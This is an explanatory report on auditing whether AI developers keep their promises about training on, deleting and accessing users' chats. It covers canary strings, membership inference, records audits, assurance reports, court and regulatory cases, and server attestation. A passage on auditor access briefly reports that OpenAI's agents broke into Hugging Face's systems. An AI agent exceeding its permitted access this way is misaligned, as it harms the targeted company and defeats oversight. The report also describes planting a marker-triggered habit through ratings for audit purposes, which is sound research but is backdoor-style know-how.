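The ranking requires the model's probabilities, which chat apps don't display. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) point out in *Behavioral Canaries* that OpenAI and Google provide token probabilities through their programming interfaces, though not for every model and perhaps not permanently. An interface may also give probabilities only for text the model generates, but the auditor needs them for strings the auditor chooses.

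An auditor who can't see the model's probabilities can count its replies instead. For example, the planted sentence might be "The code for the Tarvin greenhouse is 482", where the place name is invented and the number is drawn at random from the 1,000 numbers from 000 to 999. The auditor later asks the model many times to complete the sentence and ranks the numbers by how often each appears. If ties count as failures, the probability that the planted number comes first by luck is again at most 1 in 1,000. The model may favor some other number, such as 427, but the auditor is unlikely to have drawn that one.

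Counting how often the planted number appears in replies takes far more queries. Suppose training tripled its probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. In 1,000 replies it would appear about three times, but three or four of the other numbers would probably appear five times or more by chance. In 100,000 replies it would appear about 300 times, while a typical other number would appear about 100 times, give or take 10.

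Occasionally a model reproduces planted text word for word. If a planted sentence ends in nine random digits, a model that is only guessing has a one-in-a-billion chance of completing it correctly on the first attempt. A correct completion would therefore be hard to dispute, but few texts leave a trace that strong.

### How many chats to plant

A developer that breaks its promise may still train on only some of its users' chats. If it selects each chat with probability s, the chance that it selects at least one of n planted chats is

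1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If the developer samples 1% of chats at random, the chance that it picks at least one of an auditor's 300 planted chats is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it samples 0.1%, the auditor needs to plant about 3,000 chats for the same chance.

The formula assumes that each chat is selected independently. If the developer instead selects whole accounts, 300 chats in one account count as a single draw. To be safe, the auditor would spread the chats over 300 accounts, each with its own planted string.

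Testing 300 strings also makes a false positive more likely. If the auditor ranks each string within its own list of 1,000, the chance that at least one comes first even if the model was trained on none of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Ranking each string against 99,999 alternatives reduces this to about 0.3%. The alternatives are easy to generate, but the auditor has to score them all, and a string that left only a faint trace is less likely to rank first among so many.

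### Why a selected chat may leave nothing to find

The 95% is the chance that the developer selects a planted chat, and the chance of detecting it may be much lower. Developers usually clean data before training on it, which may remove a random string. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* describes Privacy Filter, a small model whose intended uses include preparing text for AI training. It masks eight kinds of sensitive content, including account numbers, web addresses and secrets such as passwords. A filter like this could mask the canary but leave the rest of the chat in the training set. The test would then find nothing, even though the developer had broken its promise.

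A filter can have this effect without targeting canaries. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses canaries for a different purpose, to trace AI agents to the people who run them. Most ordinary methods of extracting text from web pages preserved the planted strings, but software that removes anything shaped like an identifier deleted them.

An auditor who plants the same string in many chats gets a stronger trace if the developer uses several of them, but deduplication, the removal of repeated text, may leave one copy or none. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight, at a false positive rate of about 1%. They had only about 100 pairs at each of the higher counts, so these percentages are rough.

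A developer can also have a model summarise chats, or write new examples based on them, and train on the results. This could remove the canary but keep the user's ideas. Even a change of format weakens the trace. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in one text format and tested the model with the same papers in another, the effect was only about a third as large as when the formats matched.

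Later training also weakens the trace. Documents that the researchers inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. But the training that turned the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect.

These losses multiply. If only one selected chat in 20 left a detectable trace, the auditor would have about a 14% chance of finding a trace with the 300 planted chats, and would need about 6,000 planted chats for a 95% chance.

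Training on users' ratings is even harder to detect, because it teaches a model which kinds of reply people prefer and does little to make it memorise wording. Chen and colleagues, who work at Google, planted random strings in documents and simulated developers that trained on ratings, some with the documents and some without. The test ranked a model trained with the documents above one trained without them 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

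They had more success training a habit into the model. They put a rare marker in some documents and, whenever it was present, gave better ratings to replies with a particular feature, such as a specific row of emoji. If a developer trains on both the documents and the ratings, its model should become slightly more likely to produce the emoji when the marker is present. In 100 simulated training runs for each of two datasets, this test caught 67% of violations on one and 60% on the other, with a false positive rate of 10%. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the signal vanished below 0.1%. The models were small, and the researchers did not test a production service.

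This method can't test the opt-out on a personal ChatGPT account, because it depends on rating replies and OpenAI's opt-out doesn't cover rated conversations. It would suit a promise without that exception, such as a business contract that forbids all training on uploaded documents.

For ordinary training, the auditor can make canaries harder to filter by using the coin flip from the OLMo experiment. The auditor writes two plausible messages of similar length and subject, with nothing that looks like a password, then flips a coin to decide which to send and keeps the other offline. If the developer did not train on the sent messages, they would have the lower loss in about 50 of 100 pairs, and the chance of 65 or more would be about 0.2%. Because the effect of training is small, the auditor would get a better test by measuring how much lower each message's loss is than under an older model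 released before the auditor sent anything. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier published version of OLMo this way, and 13 with the near-perfect comparison. Successive commercial models probably differ more than those versions of OLMo, so an auditor should plan for more pairs.

### Random identifiers that people already use

A user who becomes suspicious after the model's release is too late to plant anything in its training data. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) propose using random strings already in the data, such as file hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Each type follows a known format, so an auditor can generate as many new strings as needed. The generated strings provide the fair comparison set that ordinary text lacks, because a real hash was no more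 predictable than a generated one before training.

Rossi and colleagues took 100 real identifiers from a dataset and generated 127 alternatives for each. They scored all of them with several membership inference methods, combined the scores and ranked each real identifier against its alternatives. If the model never saw the dataset, the real identifiers should be spread evenly over the ranks. They concluded that the model had trained on the dataset if a spread at least as uneven as the one they found would occur less than 1% of the time without such training.

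The researchers used three Pythia models with between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters and one OLMo model with 7 billion, all of which have public training data. In the main tests, they correctly identified all 31 combinations of a model and a part of its training data. They had no false positives in seven tests on data that the models had not seen, but that result alone would be compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 35%. A better reason to expect a low rate is that the test is designed so that the comparison strings come from the same random process as the real ones. The researchers also showed that a generator that gets details such as capital letters wrong can make unseen data look like training data.

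Rossi and colleagues did not test proprietary models, because they wanted to check every answer against the actual training data. Applying the method to conversations would raise another difficulty, because a hash that a programmer pastes into a chat may also be on GitHub. A model could learn it there without the developer breaking any promise about chats. The auditor would need many identifiers that exist nowhere in public, such as hashes of private files. Filters that remove canaries could remove these too.

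### Fingerprints of a whole dataset

In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026) look for a dataset's characteristic mixture of subject and vocabulary in a model's output, without using planted strings or probabilities. Their method tests for data used in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a specialised task.

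The auditor first gives the model nearly empty prompts, to avoid suggesting a subject, and then alters its replies to make new prompts. Next, the auditor compares about 2,000 replies with about 2,000 texts from the suspect dataset. The comparison gives extra weight to distinctive words and produces a score between 0 and 1. A score that stays above 0.5 after the auditor allows for sampling error counts as evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

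Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B) on medical texts and American court judgments. To imitate a dishonest developer, they also tried paraphrasing the data first, or training one model on it and using that model to teach another. The method detected 95.62% of the cases in which they had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.38% of the others. Those rates are averages over a range of thresholds that the researchers found to work well on the same experiments, so the method might do worse on new data.

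The researchers tested one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, after fine-tuning it on 3,000 medical texts. Those texts scored above 0.76, while unrelated medical texts scored about 0.42. This shows that the method can work through a commercial interface. The result isn't evidence about OpenAI's own training, because the researchers supplied the data.

A more basic limitation for individual users is that a match can't show that a developer trained on any particular conversation. In one test, Huang and colleagues trained a model on half of a dataset and compared its replies with the other half, and the method still reported a match. They intended this, because the owner of a stolen dataset may not know which part the thief used. A clinic with thousands of distinctive transcripts could use the method to check a suspicious medical chatbot, but it would still have to rule out training on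 similar transcripts from elsewhere. One person's chats would be a tiny share of a large model's training data, so they are unlikely to change how it generally writes.

### What a result can establish about an opt-out

Researchers have searched commercial models for copyrighted books, but no published experiment appears to have planted canaries in a commercial chatbot to test whether the developer respects a training opt-out. Informal remarks online about such tests give too little detail to assess. The arithmetic is sound, but the detection rates come from open models, so nobody knows how well such a test would work on a current commercial model.

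Testers should plant canaries in two groups of accounts, one with training allowed and one with it turned off. The first group shows whether the test can detect canaries at all.

| Canaries where training is allowed | Canaries where it is turned off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Detected | The developer probably trained on opted-out chats, unless the strings got in by another route |
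| Detected | Not detected | The setting has an effect, but it may still fail occasionally |
| Not detected | Detected | The finding stands, but the auditor should first look for mixed-up accounts or another route |
| Not detected | Not detected | No conclusion, because the test missed even permitted training |

A positive result can show that the developer broke its promise if a canary from an opted-out account ranks first among 100,000 strings, the auditor has kept the list secret, and no feedback, safety flag or public link explains how the string got into the training data.

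A negative result can't confirm the promise in the same way. Suppose the auditor uses 300 accounts in each group and detects 20 canaries where training is allowed and none where it is turned off. If the setting did nothing, each detection would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of this outcome would be about one in a million, so the setting clearly does something. But suppose it fails for one account in 100, perhaps because one copy of the data skips the check. The auditor would then expect 0.2 detections among the opted-out accounts, and would find none about 82% of the time.

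## Inspecting a developer's records and systems

A training opt-out that fails for one account in 100 would probably go undetected in a canary test. An auditor inside the company can look directly for the cause, such as a copy of the chats that nobody connected to the opt-out setting. To find it, the auditor needs the code that selects chats for training, the logs of training jobs and the lists of who can open which data.

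Much of the debate about auditors' access has concerned the model rather than the developer's records and systems. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how an auditor's performance varies with access to a model's internals, the number of queries and computing power. They simulated three tasks: estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, catching a developer that reports a false response, and detecting lies by a language model. Queries and computing power mattered more for comparing the groups, while access to the internals mattered more for catching false responses and lies. None of the tasks concerns data use, although the researchers say the method could extend to documentation and logs. Full access to a model would let an auditor compute its loss on any canary, but wouldn't show which copy of the chats the developer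 had trained on.

Auditors also need enough time and the freedom to widen their scope. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside inquiry into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An audit of data use would be hard to complete on those terms. Six days is a short time to find every copy of the chats, and an auditor who discovers an unexpected copy needs to be able to ask new questions about it.

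### From the chat log to a training run

The auditor starts by listing every store of conversation data. These will include the database behind the user's chat history, backups, error logs that captured part of a request, chats that a safety system flagged, chats that users sent as feedback, tables that analysts built to study usage, copies at suppliers, and files that engineers prepared for training. The company's engineers can usually draw a diagram of all this, but they tend to draw the system as they designed it, which may differ from the one that is running. To find stores missing from the diagram, the auditor can send a random string in a chat from a test account and have staff search every storage system for it a day later and again after a month.

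The auditor next checks data lineage, the record of where a dataset came from, how people changed it and what used it. The auditor picks a finished training run and traces its data back to the chat database. The run's configuration should list its input files, and the company's logs should show which program wrote each file and what data that program read. Because an engineer can replace a file and keep its name, the auditor also compares each file's hash with the one the training job recorded when it read the file. If the job didn't record a hash, the auditor can't be sure that the archived file is the one the developer trained on.

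Canada's privacy regulators obtained an unusually detailed description of such a chain. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI said it used only a subset of chats to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. It separated those chats from the users' accounts, removed certain identifiers with another company's filter, and told its reviewers to exclude anything that might include personal information. It kept the chats for up to three years.

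Separating chats from accounts protects users, but once the account number is gone, nobody can look up whether the user had opted out. The auditor then has to test the step just before the separation, while the selection program still has the account number. Alternatively, the developer could keep a sealed table linking each training chat to its account and open it only for audits. That would make the audit much easier, but anyone who stole the table could use it to identify the users.

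Opt-outs can also arrive by several routes. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, users had to contact OpenAI's support staff to opt out. OpenAI added an online form in February 2023, an account setting that April and a privacy portal in October. An auditor would sample opt-outs from each route and check that they reached the table the selection program reads. The early requests to support staff seem the most likely to be missing, since somebody presumably had to enter them by hand.

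Then the auditor runs the selection program on test accounts: one that allows training, one that has opted out, one that opted out after sending its chats, and one that opted out but rated a reply. The auditor has to repeat this for every copy that feeds a training job, because each may get the settings differently. If one copy updates its settings only once a day, a chat sent an hour after the user opts out could still end up in the training data.

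The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports a fault that this test would have missed. For a time, people who used ChatGPT in a phone's browser without an account couldn't find the opt-out in their settings. OpenAI said it fixed this on 4 November 2025. The training records for those users could have contained no errors, because the users had never managed to opt out.

### Deletion and access

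To test deletion, the auditor samples real deletion requests older than the promised limit, adds some from test accounts, and searches for the chats in every data store on the map. The search should include anything the company made from a chat, such as a summary or a note in the assistant's memory of the user. A company that deletes a chat and keeps a summary of it may have followed the exact wording of its policy, but the user would probably want to know that the summary still exists.

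Deleting a chat from backups is harder, because engineers often can't remove it without rebuilding the whole archive. Many companies let old backups expire instead. If a developer clears a deleted chat from its live systems after 30 days and keeps each backup for 90 days, the last backup containing the chat could survive until day 120. That would break a promise to delete from "back-end storage within 30 days" only if the promise covers backups, so the auditor should get a written answer on that before testing.

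The auditor should also have the company restore an old backup on an isolated machine. The backup will contain chats that users deleted after the backup date, so the auditor should check whether the restoration procedure deletes them again before the system goes back into use. A company that has never rehearsed this may restore thousands of deleted chats after its next hardware failure, and those chats could then enter a training file.

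To check access, the auditor compares the list of people who can open chats with the staff list and each person's job. Reviews of this kind often find former employees, and contractors whose projects have ended, still on the access list. Shared accounts are worse because the auditor can't tell from the log who used them. The auditor then picks some cases where someone opened a chat and asks for the reason, which might be a support request or an abuse report.

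An access log can also be incomplete. Reviewers may use a tool that records every chat they open, while a database engineer can read the same chats with a query that leaves no entry in that log. The auditor can test this by asking an engineer to read a test chat in each possible way and then checking the log for each access. Verifying Anthropic's denial about its molecular biology team would require this kind of check.

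### Finding what the list leaves out

Suppose a developer gives the auditor a list of 40 training files. The auditor can take chats from those files and look for the permission behind each one. Accountants call this vouching, and Aegis worked in this direction when it matched location requests to consent records. An auditor can use vouching to find chats that shouldn't be in the 40 files, but not to find out whether the developer left a file off the list.

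To find a missing file, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction, which accountants call tracing. The auditor starts from a count that the list's writers didn't produce and checks that everything counted is on the list. For training, the count could come from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, or from a cloud provider's bills. The bills are particularly useful because they come from outside the company.

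Auditors can detect large undisclosed training runs by counting computing time, but they can miss small ones. Suppose a company's chips ran for 10 million hours in a month and the listed jobs account for 9.99 million. The other 10,000 hours could be tests and failed jobs, but they could also include many fine-tuning runs on private chats. Small runs are easier to detect by checking which programs read the data. Storage systems can log every program that opens a file, so the auditor can list every program that opened a store of conversation data and ask what each one did with it. The auditor then adds any copies those programs made to the map and repeats the check for each copy.

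This check is only as reliable as the storage log, so the auditor has to find out who can edit the log or switch it off, and whether it covers every store for the whole period. Even so, a dishonest developer would have to falsify the file list, the scheduler's records, the storage log and perhaps a supplier's bill consistently, which is much harder than leaving one line off a list. An honest developer that forgot to list a file would probably discover the omission at this stage.

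### What a clean sample can show

A large developer may have a billion training records, and an auditor can investigate only some of them by hand. If 0.1% of the records break the developer's promise, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none of them is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no violations in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of all the records break the promise. For a random sample of n records with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n.

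In a billion records, 0.1% is a million, so the clean sample can't rule out nearly a million faults. To lower the bound to one record in a million, the auditor would need to check about three million records and find no faults. Software can avoid sampling error by comparing all billion records with the table of opt-outs, but the result depends on the table being accurate. The hand-checked sample is still useful for testing whether the table matches what users chose.

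A random sample of training records is also a poor test of an opt-out that few people use. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that only a negligible number of users in Canada had opted out by October 2023. Suppose one user in 5,000 had opted out, and the developer ignored every one of them. If those users chatted as much as everyone else, only one training record in 5,000 would come from someone who had opted out. A sample of 3,000 records would include none of these, and so fail to reveal the problem, about 55% of the time.

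The auditor should start from the opted-out accounts instead. If the auditor searches the training files for chats from 300 randomly chosen opted-out accounts and finds none, the failure rate among such accounts is probably below 1%. This bound is looser than 0.1% but much more informative, because it concerns the people to whom the company made the promise. The search requires a way to recognise their chats after the developer has separated them from their accounts.

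Faults also tend to cluster. If one program out of ten skips the opt-out check and supplies 0.05% of all records, a sample of 3,000 will include one or two of its records on average, and may include none. Taking 300 records from each program would expose the fault almost immediately, but would give a weaker bound of about 1% for each of the other programs.

The 95% figure assumes that the auditor draws the sample from a complete list and recognises every fault. If the auditor's check catches only half the faults, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it catches none, as when a carrier's provider attached a forged consent record to a request, a clean sample sets no bound. Records that the developer left off the list could all be faulty without affecting the result.

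### What SOC 2 and ISO reports cover

Few customers can carry out such tests, so developers offer them assurance reports, in which an auditor gives a signed opinion on whether a company's stated controls exist and work. SOC 2, the usual report for American technology companies, follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three months to a year.

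The company writes the description of the system, lists its controls and decides which products to include. The report must cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A report that covers only security could be entirely favourable even if the developer trains on chats it promised not to use, because training by authorised employees isn't a security breach. The privacy criteria are more relevant because they include whether a company uses personal information for the purposes it has stated.

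ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates cover a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. ISO 27001 applies to information security, and ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies to the development and use of AI. The company defines the scope, and the certifier checks that the scope is justified and that the company follows its procedures.

| Report | What the auditor examines | What it could show about training on chats |
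|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the listed controls worked during a stated period | That the opt-out worked in the auditor's tests, if the company listed it as a control |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | That the company controls who can reach the chats |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI, including records of where data came from | That a procedure for tracking data exists, but not what a given training run used |

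Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer SOC 2 Type 2 reports. Customers generally have to accept confidentiality terms to read the full reports. OpenAI has said its SOC 2 work covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, where it doesn't train on customers' content by default. That scope leaves out personal accounts, whose users have to opt out to keep their content from being used for training.

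Neither company appears to have published anything showing that an assurance auditor tested a promise about training on consumer chats. A confidential report could include such a test. A business customer with access to the report can check fairly quickly, because a SOC 2 Type 2 report lists each control beside the auditor's test and its result. If no entry mentions training data, the auditor's opinion doesn't cover it.

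### The privacy assessments at Facebook

Facebook had outside privacy assessors for years before the public learned about Cambridge Analytica. In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement order required Facebook to have a comprehensive privacy programme and to get an assessment from an independent professional every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

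PwC worked much as a SOC 2 auditor does. Facebook described its privacy programme and asserted that its controls were effective, and PwC tested those controls by interviewing staff, reading policies and examining samples of documents. Such tests can establish that a company has a rule for app developers and a team that enforces it, but they are weak evidence about what the developers do with the data once they have it.

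PwC noticed part of this problem in its 2013 assessment, when it tested Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones. It found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners followed its rules on data use, but its overall opinion was still favourable. The finding about the partnerships was blacked out in the public version of the assessment and came to light only in 2018, when Facebook disclosed it to Senator Ron Wyden and *The New York Times* reported it.

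Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher, used a personality quiz to collect data about the people who took it and their Facebook friends. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. *The Guardian* reported on this in December 2015, and Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it was gone. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

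Kogan had collected much of the data before that period began, so it would be unfair to expect PwC to have detected the collection as it happened. But Facebook learned of the transfer during the period, and its response relied on assurances from the people who had misused the data. An assessor who started from known complaints and traced where the data had gone might have questioned those assurances. In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order that requires assessors to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and bars them from relying primarily on what Facebook's management tells them.

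### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can force a company to produce records that it would not show a hired auditor. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers' lawyers wanted to search the training data and the logs of ChatGPT's responses to users.

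Those logs were disappearing as users deleted their chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his view that one could infer some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

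A court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep newly deleted chats, a duty that OpenAI said ended on 26 September 2025. Until then, a test could have found deleted chats well past the 30-day limit without showing that OpenAI had broken its promise, because OpenAI makes an exception for legal reasons. An auditor therefore has to ask about court orders before testing deletion.

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* puts this at 0.5% of the logs OpenAI had preserved, which implies a total of about four billion. OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample and offered search results instead. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed her order on 5 January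 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

The publishers, writing as News Plaintiffs (2026), allege that the sample of twenty million logs wasn't random. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, they argue that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and replaced millions of the logs selected for the sample. OpenAI had told the court that it had not retained a "fraction" of conversations on its free and paid personal plans. If the missing chats differ from the rest, as Stein thought one could infer, a larger sample of the surviving ones wouldn't correct the resulting error.

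The motion also concerns what OpenAI could search. In September 2024 the company told the court that it lacked tools to search its training datasets efficiently. The court had the publishers search the data themselves, on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In May 2025 an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no way to search a large set of output logs for specific content. After questioning him again in April 2026, News Plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI could do both kinds of search and had done so before the first of those plaintiffs sued. The public copy of the motion has the key testimony blacked out, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the allegation.

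OpenAI replied on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices in a large lawsuit, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). No ruling on the sanctions appears to have followed. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were also still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle some or all of the case without a trial.

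The case has shown that OpenAI holds billions of chats and that outsiders can examine millions of them under court supervision. It hasn't tested the training opt-out, because the publishers were looking for their own articles. To find out whether opted-out chats were used in training, someone would need similar access but would have to search for different text.

### The Italian and Canadian investigations

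Privacy regulators have asked more directly about users' data. On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, soon issued an emergency ban and opened an investigation. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been transparent enough with users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). These findings concern OpenAI's legal grounds and what it told people, so they don't show whether its systems respected an opt-out.

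The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. That ground concerned jurisdiction, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The annulment therefore doesn't clear OpenAI's practices, but it leaves an auditor with little to use, particularly since the Garante has removed the decision from its website, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports.

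Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023 and reported on 6 May 2026. OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational considerations. The regulators relied instead on written answers sent through OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with employees, and their own tests of ChatGPT as ordinary users.

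The regulators still found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without finalising a formal policy on how long to keep personal information, and that it had no retention schedule for the raw text it collected from websites. Until April 2024, users who opted out of training through their settings also had to give up their chat history, which the regulators called a "deceptive design pattern". These were mostly facts that OpenAI disclosed or that any user could observe. The regulators sometimes did not get the internal evidence they needed. For example, OpenAI said that it periodically reviewed whether to keep its training data, but supplied no internal policies to corroborate this.

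The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes a practice that bears on the dispute in New York. If OpenAI can't confirm that personal information belongs to the person asking about it, it tells that person only whether their name appears in the training datasets. OpenAI must therefore have some way of searching those datasets for a name. That doesn't prove the publishers right, because the regulators give no date for the practice and searching for one name is simpler than searching for millions of articles. But an auditor who is told that a search is impossible could reasonably ask how OpenAI answers these requests.

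The four regulators agreed that OpenAI had broken privacy law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but disagreed on whether it had since fixed the violations. The federal commissioner, who can only make recommendations, considered the matter conditionally resolved. OpenAI had retired both models and built a better filter for personal information, though the evidence that the filter worked came from OpenAI's own evaluations. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the web data used to train its models and could not get that consent. Quebec left its findings on consent and retention unresolved and recommended that OpenAI keep chats out of training unless users opt in.

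OpenAI disputed the findings but promised to send the regulators quarterly reports with corroborating evidence until it had met its commitments. It also promised a report by early November 2026 confirming that it had strong controls to keep retired datasets out of model development. OpenAI would write that report itself, and none of its listed commitments gives the regulators the system access it had refused them.

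## Technical proofs of how data was processed

Canada's privacy regulators had to rely largely on OpenAI's own answers. Some companies have built AI services that require less trust, in which a user's phone checks what software the server is running before sending a message and sends nothing if the check fails. Cryptographers have also developed ways for a company to prove a fact about a model without revealing it. Such evidence can be stronger than an interview or a document, but each proof covers one exact claim, which may be narrower than the promise a user cares about.

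### How a phone checks a server

Encryption normally protects a chat only on its way to the developer. The model has to work on readable text, so the server decrypts the message, and anyone who controls the server can then copy it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates to prevent this. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, even for administrators.

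The user still has to find out whether a distant server really has such an environment and what is running in it. Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, supplies the evidence. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how this works for AI features such as summaries of unread messages. The system runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, and the check goes roughly as follows:

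1. When the server starts, the AMD chip computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement, and any change to that software would change it. The measured software then checks the hashes of the programs that load later.
2. The phone contacts the server and sends a random number that it has just generated.
3. Software inside the protected environment creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that ties the measurement to the new public key and the phone's random number. It signs with a key derived from a secret that AMD fused into that particular chip.
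4. The phone traces the signature back to AMD's root key, which Meta has built into WhatsApp. It also checks that the random number is its own.
5. The phone checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed the software's hashes as entries in a log, and that the entries haven't expired or been revoked.
6. If every check succeeds, the phone sends the message over a connection that only the software inside the environment can decrypt.

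The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Software that saved every message would still have a valid measurement, so somebody has to read the software itself. Phones accept only versions that are entered in the log, so if Meta built a special version to spy on one journalist, researchers could see that an extra version existed and ask to inspect it. The researchers have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly. Meta notes that the log is a simple list without the tree of hashes that some public logs use to expose changes to old entries.

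Attestation can make it much easier to audit a promise that something never happens. If only one known set of programs can ever read a user's message, the auditor can examine those programs for ways that data could leave, instead of searching every place where a copy might be. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system with few such ways, because its servers have no remote shell for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and only specified logs and metrics can leave. Each server's chip also replaces the random key that encrypts the data volume at every reboot, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

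### Valid attestations from compromised servers

Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited Meta's system before its launch and found several ways to defeat the check while every signature remained valid. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server loaded some configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used one of these files to make the server load an extra program that sent every message to another machine. The phone would still have received a valid attestation for the published software, so it would have sent the message. Meta now restricts what those files can contain.

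The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, so an attacker could have described a fake device in them and given it access to the protected memory. Meta added a check of these tables to the measured startup process.

The random number in step 2 fixes an earlier flaw. The server's report originally contained nothing from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. The phone also used to accept the security update level that the firmware reported for itself, so compromised firmware could have supplied false evidence, much as Securus did with its consent records. The phone now reads the update level from a certificate signed by AMD.

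Trail of Bits concluded that these were implementation errors and that the basic idea was sound. That seems fair, but users depend on the system Meta actually built, and other companies could easily make the same mistakes. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything the server loads and check whether the attestation covers each item.

### What Apple, Google and Meta let outsiders check

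Apple has gone furthest in publishing its software. It promises to release the software image of every production build, and its devices send data only to servers running software in a public log. According to SecurityWeek, it has also released the source code of several components, including one that validates attestations and one that filters logs, and offers researchers $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a build to publish its image, so people may use a version for weeks before outsiders can read it. Outsiders could still use the log entry to establish later what had been running.

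Much of this originally depended on Apple alone, because it designs the chips, writes the software and makes the phones that do the checking. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a partial remedy. In 2026, Apple began running some requests in Google's data centres on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. There, attestation for components that could leak user data depends on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to fake it. But Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It also phased in the protections over a summer preview, so an auditor investigating a request from those months would need to know which protections were active that day.

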